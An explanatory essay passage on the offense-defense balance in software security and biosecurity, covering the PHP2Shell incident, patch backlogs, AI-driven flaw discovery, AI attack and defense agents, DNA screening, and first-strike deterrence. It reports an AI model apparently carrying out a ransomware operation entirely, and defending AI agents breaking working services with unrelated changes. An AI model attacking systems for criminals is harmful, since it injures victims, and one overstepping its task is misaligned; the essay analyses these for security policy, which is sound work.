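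Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Criminals break into companies, encrypt their files and demand a ransom for the key. This does not make encryption fail the test, because the criminals' power over the victim comes from the break-in. Encryption alone gives nobody access to another person's computer, and a criminal who already had access could hold the company to ransom by stealing the files instead. The more serious complaint is that encryption also hides criminals from the police. This is a version of the first-strike problem, since hiding them protects them from the consequences of what they do to others.

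A proof of correctness shows mathematically that a program does exactly what its written specification requires. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed one for seL4, the small core of an operating system. Publishing such a proof gives attackers very little, because the program does not contain the flaws that the proof rules out. The tools that produce proofs are more useful to attackers, because someone who tries to prove another person's program correct and fails may learn exactly where it is broken.

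The test catches shared hardware and protectors with dangerous powers. It catches shared knowledge only if people apply it separately to the research behind a tool, and it misses defenses that make a first strike safer. Gubrud's shelters pass it easily, and so would a vaccine that a government gave to its own soldiers before releasing a disease. When a tool's owners also have weapons, people therefore also need to ask whether the protection would let the owners use those weapons more safely.

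Wide distribution helps with only some of these cases. If everyone has a mask that stops a poison gas, the gas is of little use to anyone, and the mask works equally well whoever attacks first. Missile shields are different because they can run out of interceptors. If both countries in the earlier example had a shield that stopped 100 warheads, whichever struck first could still destroy most of the other's missiles, and its shield could stop the rest.

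## Software: tools that find flaws for defenders and attackers

Unlike interceptors, software patches never run out, so software seems well suited to distributed security. But anyone can study a patch, including attackers.

### From discovery to installation

Someone finds a flaw and reports it to the program's maintainers, who write a fix, test it and release it, often after sending advance copies to companies that package the program for others. Each user then has to install the fix.

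Releasing a security fix puts users who are slow to install it at greater risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong with the old one, which is usually much easier than finding the flaw from scratch. Maintainers therefore try to keep a serious flaw secret until the fix is ready, and then release the fix to everyone at once.

In October 2026 this plan failed for PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. A developer working for the PHP project had noticed signs of one in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) ("The PHP vulnerability problem 'will happen again'"). Nobody had yet shown how to attack it, each proposed fix had drawbacks, and the maintainers could not agree on one. Tom's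 Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) describes the team as one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

The last days before the fix were chaotic. The table draws on @IT's history, a timeline in Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) based on the company's own traffic records, and a report about Amazon's decoy servers in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Calif and Chainguard are security companies.

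| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI separately report the cause of the first flaw, and Calif shows that it could let an attacker take over a server |
| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record attempts to use the flaws |
| October 20, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalog numbers leak, and the PHP team soon moves the release forward by a day |
| October 20, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of a working attack |
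| October 21, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after the flaws |
| October 21, 07:41 | Chainguard releases software containing the fix, more than six hours early |
| October 21, 14:00 | The PHP team releases the fix to everyone |

Chainguard's mistake gave attackers a finished fix to study while most users still had none. But scanning had already begun almost four hours earlier, and someone had tried the flaws four days earlier. Nobody knows how that first attacker learned of them.

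Rescorla argued that attackers seldom rediscover the flaws defenders find, and the reports of August 11 are relevant to that argument. Two teams reported the same underlying flaw that day, and a third company, Wiz, reported another way to attack it within two weeks. The findings may not have been fully independent, because the earlier warning signs could have guided some of them. Such overlap makes it more useful for defenders to search for flaws, but it also makes each week between a report and the release of a fix more dangerous. In this case, the fix was released ten weeks after the report.

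Fastly's records also show how poorly Jervis's idea of distinguishability fits software. About a third of the traffic from tools named after PHP2Shell carried defensive labels such as "authorized exposure check". Many organizations probably were checking their own servers, but an attacker can use the same label.

### What followed the PHP fix

Britain's cybersecurity agency advised anyone who couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. The Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took down websites, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site hosting its advice, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026).

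Nearly a week after the release, only about a quarter of the 43.7 million PHP services that reveal their version were running a fixed version. Updates had surged for two days and then dropped sharply. The count may miss some fixed services, because some suppliers repair an old version without changing its number. Still, Tom's Hardware reports that 73 percent of PHP installations run versions that no longer get support.

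Many people expected a disaster because so many servers were exposed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on October 26. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, and a researcher had seen 35 succeed against decoy servers set up to be easy to attack. No one had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organization.

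Real break-ins came to light in November. According to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026), suspected China-linked hackers had entered a network affiliated with the US government, and the security firm Dream had found dozens of compromised firewalls. More than half of the exposed servers still lacked the fix by then. Yet about three weeks after the release, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins despite millions of attempts.

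Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether October was a real emergency or an overreaction. Rapid patching and taking websites offline may have prevented some attacks, so the small number of break-ins doesn't prove that people overreacted. But tens of millions of servers stayed exposed, and most of them weren't broken into either, probably because the attack was difficult and depended on each server's exact version and setup. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains that one version of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a program behind. Installing the patch afterward doesn't stop an attacker from using a stolen password.

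### Advantages on both sides

PHP is only one program, and researchers disagree about whether attack or defense is easier in software generally. Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments for each side in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*.

| Arguments that defenders have the advantage | Arguments that attackers have the advantage |
|---|---|
| An attacker must get through every layer of defense | An attacker needs only one success |
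| There are more defenders than attackers | Attackers choose whom to strike |
| Attacks take time | Attackers choose when to strike |
| Defenders decide how their systems are built | Attackers choose their goals |
| Defenders can watch their own networks | Targets are easy to find |
| Defenders can add resources where they need them | Defenders have more bureaucracy |
| Defenses can be resilient | Defenses have to be reliable |
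| Attackers risk escalation | Defenders have systematic weaknesses |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Defenders have systemic weaknesses |

Both claims in the first row can be true of the same network, even though they seem contradictory. Suppose a company has ten separate ways in, and an attacker has a 20 percent chance at each. The attacker will get in 89 percent of the time. If the valuable files lie behind three more barriers, each with the same 20 percent chance, the attacker will reach them less than 1 percent of the time. One success is enough to enter the network, but not to get through it if it is well divided. The calculation assumes that the barriers fail independently. If one stolen administrator's password opens all three, they protect the files little better than a single barrier would.

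Lohn also found it hard to express the balance between offense and defense as a single cost ratio. Estimates of an attack's cost differ by a factor of a million, and the ratio depends on whether one counts money, damage, coercion or inconvenience. Lohn expects AI to help defenders in some ways and attackers in others, and concludes that the field is too varied for one answer. This conclusion is reasonable, but it does not establish which advantages matter most to a particular organization.

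### Organizations that patch late

Many of the defensive advantages help only defenders who use them. A company can watch its network, but it may have nobody to do it. This is common among the trailing-edge organizations that Murphy and Stone describe. The British survey that found few businesses with a two-week update policy also found that only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

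Such companies have relied on a shortage of criminals who can choose a target, adapt an attack and find their way around an unfamiliar network. The shortage exists partly because many people with these skills have well-paid legal jobs. Police have also identified attackers by their habits, such as reusing the same malicious code.

Suppose an attack on a company takes $10,000 worth of skilled labor, and one company in twenty pays a $50,000 ransom. The average return is $2,500, so the attack isn't worth making. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $2,000, even though the companies' defenses haven't changed. Criminals can then attack every company of this kind instead of picking a few.

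Murphy and Stone add that these companies can't become safe just by copying today's best defenders, because AI will also let attackers prepare sooner after a flaw becomes public.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites JadePuffer (July 2026) as the first documented ransomware operation that an AI model carried out entirely. This case shows that AI can replace human labor in an attack, but whether the predicted large surge occurs also depends on what an attack costs and how many victims pay.

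### A contest between AI agents

Few experiments compare AI attackers and defenders directly. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 matches on a commercial training platform. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with flaws. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other team's computer and another to defend its own, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Teams lost points if their computer's services stopped working.

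| Result | Teams that achieved it, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders look far better than attackers when they don't have to keep the services running, but the two are nearly level when they do. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broke something in the process. People face the same problem when they postpone an update for fear of breaking a working system.

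The result is weaker evidence of equality than it may seem. With so few matches, the data fit anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders. Attack and defense can also both succeed or both fail on the same computer. A defender can fix one flaw while an attacker enters through another, and a computer that nobody attacked successfully counts as a defensive failure if its defender fixed nothing. An owner would probably care most about whether attackers got in, and they failed to get into 33 of the 46 computers.

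The rules also favored each side in different ways. Defenders started with full control of their own computer, while attackers had only the target computer's network address. The 15-minute limit gave both sides less time than real attackers and defenders have. People sometimes had to step in to redirect the agents. The contest used a 2025 model, and Happe and colleagues cite one automated attack tool whose reported success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with models that appeared around November 2025. Defensive agents have presumably improved as well, so neither side's score is much help in predicting the result of a match held today.

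### What a doubled number of flaws means

The number of recorded software flaws has risen sharply. VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 100,222 in 2026 by November 13, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI. It also found that attackers use only about 1.4 percent of flaws, a share that has stayed stable (Clubic, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, 2026).

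If attackers keep using 1.4 percent of flaws while the total rises from 48,150 to 100,222, the number they use roughly doubles, from 674 to 1,403.

VulnCheck's list of flaws that attackers are known to use provides a more direct measure. The firm identified 884 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), and had added 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November, an increase of 54 percent with about seven weeks left in the year. These flaws made up 1.8 percent of the total given above for 2025 and 1.4 percent for 2026, so the share fell somewhat, but the danger grew because the number of exploited flaws rose.

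Most of that growth is recent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added nearly 500 flaws to the list in the first half of 2026, or about 80 a month. The mid-November figure implies that it added more than 860 in the next four and a half months, or about 190 a month. In July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no rise in exploited flaws on the US government's separate list. That was fair evidence at the time, but it predates most of VulnCheck's increase.

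These figures should be read with caution because a list of exploited flaws records when somebody noticed an attack, which may be long after it began. Closer monitoring can also lengthen the list even if attacks have not increased. The total number of recorded flaws is an even less reliable measure of danger. It has grown partly because more organizations are now allowed to assign official numbers to flaws. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number of recorded ones.

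Attackers have also become faster. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. However, the share attacked on or before the day of publication also fell, from about 29 to 23 percent.

### The backlog of repairs

Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search important software, had reported more than 23,000 findings by the middle of 2026. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger: 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so about 4 percent had a recorded fix. Some reports may be wrong or duplicate others, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger. But if most of the reports are right, anyone who stole the unpublished details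 would have several thousand usable flaws without having to search for them.

Maintainers also have to sort good reports from bad ones. The PHP team handled more than a hundred that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In January, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free program curl, ended its rewards for reporting flaws because AI-written reports were overwhelming his team.

Large companies cope better. Google fixed 433 flaws in one update to its Chrome browser, up from 11 in an equivalent update a year before, and its own staff had reported 401 of the 433. The same people could find the flaws, repair them and send the repairs to users.

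FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted in June that the work of maintainers would roughly double in 2026 while the load on those who install patches would stay steady. It reasoned that only a small, stable set of flaws needs urgent attention, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The forecast for the total number of flaws was too low by a third, and the longer list of exploited flaws suggests that the load on those who install patches has grown too.

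### Defenders' tools in criminal hands

Companies often hire testers to break into their networks and show them what a criminal could do. Cobalt Strike, a program sold by the American company Fortra, helps these testers control the computers they have broken into. Criminals have used stolen or altered copies for years to do the same.

In April 2023 Microsoft, Fortra and a health-industry security group obtained a US court order against the servers behind unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike, Fortra's security-testing tool. Microsoft linked the copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health care organizations in more than 19 countries. In June 2024 police in several countries reported 690 internet addresses associated with the copies to service providers, which had shut down 593 of them by the end of the week, according to Europol. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized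 copies in use had fallen by 80 percent in two years.

So people can take a tool back from criminals, at least in part. In this case, a single seller knew its product well, could recognize altered copies and could go to court. The effort still took years. Criminals could also switch to similar programs, so an 80 percent fall in the use of one tool doesn't mean attacks fell by nearly as much.

The new AI testing agents are harder to suppress. Many are free, and some can run on open-weight models, so there may be no seller to check customers or cut them off. Happe and colleagues add that older tools such as Metasploit gave users a fixed set of attacks, while an agent can improvise and requires much less skill to use. They expect attackers to gain most in the short term, although the agents may eventually let small organizations test their own security cheaply. Requiring a person to approve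 each step prevents accidents, but it doesn't stop criminals, who will approve the steps themselves.

Export controls have also proved clumsy. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their control list. Researchers objected that the rules would make it harder to report flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the original wording, and members later narrowed it.

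### When the protection is the way in

Attackers can also turn a defender's own security products against it. A firewall controls the traffic between a network and the internet, so it is necessarily exposed to the internet, and it often stores passwords for the systems behind it. Firewalls and similar devices at the edge of networks accounted for 191 (about 22%) of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in 2025, and for 68 of nearly 500 (about 14%) in the first half of 2026.

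PHP2Shell affected some of these products because their control pages use PHP. The attackers who entered the American network in the fall combined it with a second flaw to take over a Palo Alto Networks firewall. They then decrypted a password stored on the firewall's management server, used it to list the organization's accounts, and tried common passwords on all of them, so a device meant to be a separate barrier helped them get past the others. Check Point, another security company, traced attacks on its own gateways back to October 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Some of the intruders installed tools for destroying the servers behind the gateways.

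These cases show that a security product adds a possible way in, and that the more control it has over other systems, the more harm follows if attackers compromise it. Firewalls still block many attacks that never become news, so these cases aren't a reason for companies to remove them.

The same power can do harm without an attacker, as in the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024. The company sent out a file of new detection rules that required 21 pieces of information, but its program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, Windows crashed, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion.

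This failure was worse because the file went to all customers at about the same time. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that failed and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed. But delay is also risky, because attackers began scanning for PHP2Shell hours before the official fix appeared. A supplier has to weigh the chance that an update is faulty against the chance that an attack arrives during the wait, and the delay should be shorter for a flaw that attackers already use.

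### For whom software is offense-dominant

The same program can be far easier to attack on one owner's server than on another's. Once someone has published a working attack, using it on an unpatched server takes little more effort than copying it. If the owner updated the server the day before, the attacker may have to find a new flaw, which can take weeks of skilled work or heavy spending on AI, while the update took the owner almost no effort or money. The program is therefore offense-dominant for the owner who hasn't updated and, at the same time, probably defense-dominant for the one who has.

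Defenders probably already have the advantage over all but the richest attackers in software that its maker searches thoroughly for flaws and updates automatically, such as Chrome. This advantage could grow if the number of flaws is limited and makers are steadily removing them. PHP offers mixed evidence of this. Its team fixed 18 more flaws in November, seven of them critical, so the flaws have not run out. But the critical ones could be exploited only with unusual settings, as one would expect if the easiest flaws to exploit are removed first.

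Software is already offense-dominant for organizations that update late, whenever an attacker considers them worth attacking, and cheap AI labor will make more of them worth attacking. Better patches won't change this unless they install themselves or someone else, such as a hosting company, installs them. Most PHP servers were running a version that had received its last update four years earlier, so expecting the problem to end within months would be optimistic.

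Some devices will stay vulnerable until their owners throw them out. The manufacturer of the XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigerators, has released no fixes for it since March 2026. When VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the controller, someone tried to use one within an hour and 40 minutes. French officials had already found related controllers among the equipment compromised in the sabotage of refrigerators at about 700 supermarkets. France blames that sabotage on a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck saw no connection between that campaign and the new attempts, which it attributes to opportunists. For a supermarket that owns one of these controllers, the affordable defense is to disconnect it from the internet and replace it.

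## Biology: protective research and the means to cause an epidemic

A software company can send a patch to millions of computers within hours. A vaccine does a similar job for people, but researchers have to test it on volunteers, factories have to make billions of doses, and health workers have to give them to one person at a time. Meanwhile, the pathogen, the germ that causes the disease, copies itself without human help. This is the main reason people call biology offense-dominant.

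### Growth against organization

Scientists released the genome of the Covid-19 virus on January 10, 2020. mRNA technology gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. With this technology, designing a countermeasure from a genome now takes hours, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Yet regulators authorized the first Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the genome's release. By then the world had counted 70 million cases and 1.6 million deaths. *Could we get a pandemic vaccine in 100 days?* (Joi, 2022) calls both figures likely underestimates.

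CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine research, wants to cut the wait for a new vaccine to 100 days. According to CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission*, modelers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid vaccines on that schedule could have prevented 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

Even a vaccine developed in 100 days could come too late against a faster-spreading germ. Covid infections in China seem to have doubled every 1.6 days after the country dropped its restrictions in December 2022, according to *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025). Changes in how China reported cases may have distorted that figure. At that rate, 100 infections would become eight billion in 42 days. If they doubled every three days, it would take 79 days. These are minimum times, because real epidemics slow as people stay home or become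 immune, but they suggest that a new vaccine would usually arrive too late for the first wave.

Speed is one of five asymmetries identified in a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, summarized in Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025). Three others also favor attackers: attacks are cheaper than defenses, attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, and they can keep trying after a failure, so defenders must stop every attempt. The fifth favors defenders, who have more money and equipment and can work in the open.

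Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rely on this study in the *International AI Safety Report* when they write that offense may currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. They are right to be cautious and attribute the judgment to "one study", because Aveggio and colleagues describe broad asymmetries, and the size of *k* can't be determined from a count of four to one.

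Turner's cost figures allow a very rough estimate of *k*. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions. If the figures were $500,000 and $5 billion, *k* would be 10,000, and spreading the capability would do net harm if more than about one in 10,000 new holders attacked. But this estimate overstates the attacker's advantage, because failed attempts also cost money and one stockpile or response team can help against many attacks, as well as natural epidemics. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Amodei, who also sees an asymmetry in the attacker's favor but thinks future technology could conceivably reverse it.

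### The anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to three media offices and two US senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died, according to CIDRAP's *NRC: Data insufficient for firm conclusion in anthrax case* (2011). After seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, saying he had acted alone.

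Part of the case against Ivins rested on a flask of spores at his laboratory, which the Justice Department called the parent material for the anthrax in the letters. At the FBI's request, a committee of independent scientists reviewed the laboratory work. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the FBI had identified the strain correctly and that the genetic similarities between the letters and the flask fit the bureau's account. But the investigators had not fully explored other explanations for the similarities, such as the same mutations arising independently, and the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not examine the rest of the evidence and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

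If the FBI was right, a program meant to protect Americans from anthrax gave the attacker his material, skill and access. Rules that let only approved staff handle dangerous germs would not have stopped him, because he was approved. Even if the FBI had the wrong man, a research laboratory is a plausible source, since laboratories around the world kept the same strain. The committee also learned of inconsistent traces of the strain at an overseas site, which it thought deserved further review.

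Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so only the people whom the spores reached were harmed. A contagious germ from the same kind of laboratory could have spread from them to others.

### Making pathogens more dangerous in order to prepare for them

Some researchers deliberately make a pathogen more contagious or harmful to learn how it might evolve naturally. This is the most disputed kind of gain-of-function research, a broad term that also covers much harmless work. The dispute became public in 2011, when two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely spreads between people, so that it spread through the air between ferrets. American biosecurity advisers first asked the teams to withhold details, but the next year they accepted revised papers, which journals then published.

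Supporters of this research can point out that the kinds of mutations it studies already arise in millions of infected birds and farm animals, with no containment. If researchers know which changes bring a virus closer to spreading among people, health agencies can recognize a dangerous strain early, destroy infected flocks and start on a vaccine before the first human outbreak. The Covid figures suggest how much a few months' head start could help. Computer models and weakened viruses can give some indication of which changes matter, but supporters argue that some questions can be answered only by testing the full-strength virus.

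Opponents reply that the work could start a pandemic that would otherwise never have happened. Accidents do occur. The influenza that reappeared in 1977 was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, and many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. A virus may also evolve differently in nature from the way the researchers found, in which case their warning is of little use. Someone could misuse the published results.

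Suppose a laboratory has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, so the laboratory's research has to save more than 1,000 lives a year to be worthwhile. If the chance is one in ten million, the research has to save more than one life a year. Much of the dispute is about the chance of an escape and the number of lives the research would save, and there have been too few pandemics to measure either well. The burden of proof should probably fall on the researchers, since people who never agreed to the risk would bear most of it.

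The US government has now largely sided with the opponents. A policy dated July 20, 2026 bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). It replaces rules that relied mainly on lists of pathogens. The new definition covers work on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain harmful results. Borderline projects can still get money after an independent review. The main penalty for violators is the loss of federal funding for up to five years, which matters less to a private company or foreign laboratory that never had any.

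### How much AI helps a novice

AI could make biological attacks easier by replacing years of training. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures on a written test. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether such knowledge helps people in practice. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but a 2025 test by Anthropic found that a model without the relevant safeguards substantially helped with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon.

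*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which took place in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five safe tasks that resemble stages of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

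| Result | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Too few people finished for the first row to show much about AI's effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. More people in the AI group than in the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. However, the models often gave wrong technical details, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

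The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 did not turn a beginner into a virologist in eight weeks, but weak evidence about late 2026, because the models have improved a great deal since then and may well make fewer of those mistakes. It also couldn't measure how many people would attempt the work. If AI leads ten times as many people to try, that matters more than a 1.4-fold rise in the success rate.

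Specialized biological AI tools, such as those that design proteins, could also be misused. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23 percent of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal to let only legitimate scientists access the biological data that is easiest to misuse. Most biological data is open because it helps people find cures, so such limits could also slow medical research.

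### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, which can check the sequence and the customer before shipping. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced screening in 2009, and the US government issued voluntary guidance the next year. By one estimate, the consortium's members handle about 80 percent of the world's orders.

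Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested how well DNA suppliers screen orders. His laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 companies. Thirty-six of them shipped the pieces, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Only one company noticed the hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to ACSH, an American science advocacy group. Esvelt writes in *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that obtaining this DNA without authorization should be "exceedingly hard" but was surprisingly easy.

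In 2024 the White House issued rules that would have required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace those rules. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a group of researchers and companies, planned its own screening tests for 2024 and 2025, using different kinds of customers and sequences, according to its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*. The evidence that screening failed is therefore still stronger than the evidence that it has improved. Repeating Esvelt's test would show whether screening has improved, and the result could be reassuring, since many of the companies already wanted to screen well.

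### Defenses that work against almost any airborne germ

A vaccine works against one disease or a few related ones, but masks and air filters remove particles whatever they contain, so people can buy them years before anyone knows which germ is coming. They are also hard to turn into weapons, which makes them the kind of tool that d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's program for favoring defensive technology, would spread as widely as possible.

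Patel and colleagues estimated what the United States would need to keep essential services running through a very severe airborne epidemic. They multiplied three numbers: the factor by which a worker's mask reduces what the worker inhales, the factor by which an infected person's mask reduces what that person exhales into the room, and the number of times an hour the room's air gets the equivalent of a full cleaning. The product has to be at least 100,000. Reusable rubber respirators that filter both ways might cut exposure by a factor of 200 in each direction, or 40,000 combined, so the room's air would need the equivalent of 2.5 full cleanings an hour.

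Each person's safety depends heavily on other people's masks because the factors multiply. If infected people wore none, the room would need 500 air changes an hour instead of 2.5. The result also depends on how well the masks fit. The factor of 200 is an average from simulated work, while American regulators assume only 10 for this type of respirator, to allow for masks that fit badly. With a factor of 10 in each direction, the room would need 1,000 air changes an hour, which no ordinary building could provide. The germ in this scenario is close to the worst imaginable, and a milder one would require much less ventilation.

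| Measure | Cost or scale for the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators for 16 million essential workers | $400–800 million | Filters expire after two to five years, and most of the population gets none |
| Ten million portable air filters for their workplaces | $500 million–$1 billion | They don't protect homes or other public places |
| Genetic sequencing of wastewater from ten major airports, and of nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers | About 145 billion short stretches of genetic code a day from wastewater alone | It gives a warning but stops nothing |
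| Far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill germs in occupied rooms | Too expensive for mass use so far | Little long-term evidence on safety for people |

The first two rows total $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, excluding storage and replacement. That is very little compared with the cost of a pandemic, but the comparison depends on almost everyone using the equipment properly.

Sequencing can reveal a new germ that nobody was looking for, which matters most if people spread it before they feel ill. HIV was circulating by 1959, but doctors did not report the unusual illnesses it caused until 1981. If infections double every 1.6 days, an outbreak found 16 days sooner is about a thousandth of the size.

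Clean air alone would not stop the most contagious diseases. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* estimates that ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light in buildings everywhere would cut the spread of a measles-like germ by 68 percent. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, each would still infect about five, and the epidemic would keep growing. The same cut would end an outbreak in which each person infects 2.5 others, because each would then infect only 0.8 on average.

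*Everyday clean air* argues that relying on stockpiles leaves manufacturers without regular customers, so factories stay small, products stay clumsy and few people learn to install them. Makers of N95 masks took many months to catch up with demand in 2020. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes keeping at least one respirator per essential worker at the workplace, to avoid a scramble to deliver them. Cleaning the air every day would be better still, because it also prevents ordinary colds and flu, so people could find it worth paying for even if no attack came.

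### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might not affect them. The mirror bacteria could then spread through soil, wildlife, crops and people. The scientists thought making one was probably at least a decade away, and urged laboratories not to try.

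The closest case to this in Patel and colleagues' study is an airborne germ that multiplies and persists in the environment. Masks and filters can protect people until a vaccine arrives or an outbreak ends, but this outbreak might never end, and masks can't protect crops such as wheat. The study considers filtered shelters, with air pressure high enough to keep germs out, and sealed suits for going outside. It recommends building prototypes and answering basic questions about whether they would work, so any figure for protecting a whole country would be a guess.

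For now, prevention takes almost no effort, because laboratories only have to not make mirror bacteria. It will get harder as the techniques improve and more laboratories become able to make them. Researchers also couldn't safely build one to test defenses, because its escape from the laboratory would cause the disaster they were trying to prepare for.

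## Fear, first strikes and deterrence among many armed actors

Nobody has anything to gain from releasing mirror bacteria, so any laboratory that understands the danger has good reason to leave them alone. Weapons are different because two armed people who both want to avoid a fight may still shoot, each fearing that the other is about to.

### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether a small suspicion can grow into an attack that neither side wants. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980) begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and whoever survives can honestly claim self-defense. The example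 shows why people who armed themselves because of the security dilemma may go on to fire.

In his model, each side gets 1 if there is peace and 0 if both attack at once. A side that attacks alone gets *h*, and its victim gets −*h*. Since *h* is less than 1, both sides prefer peace. However, each side has a known probability *P* of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through madness or a technical fault.

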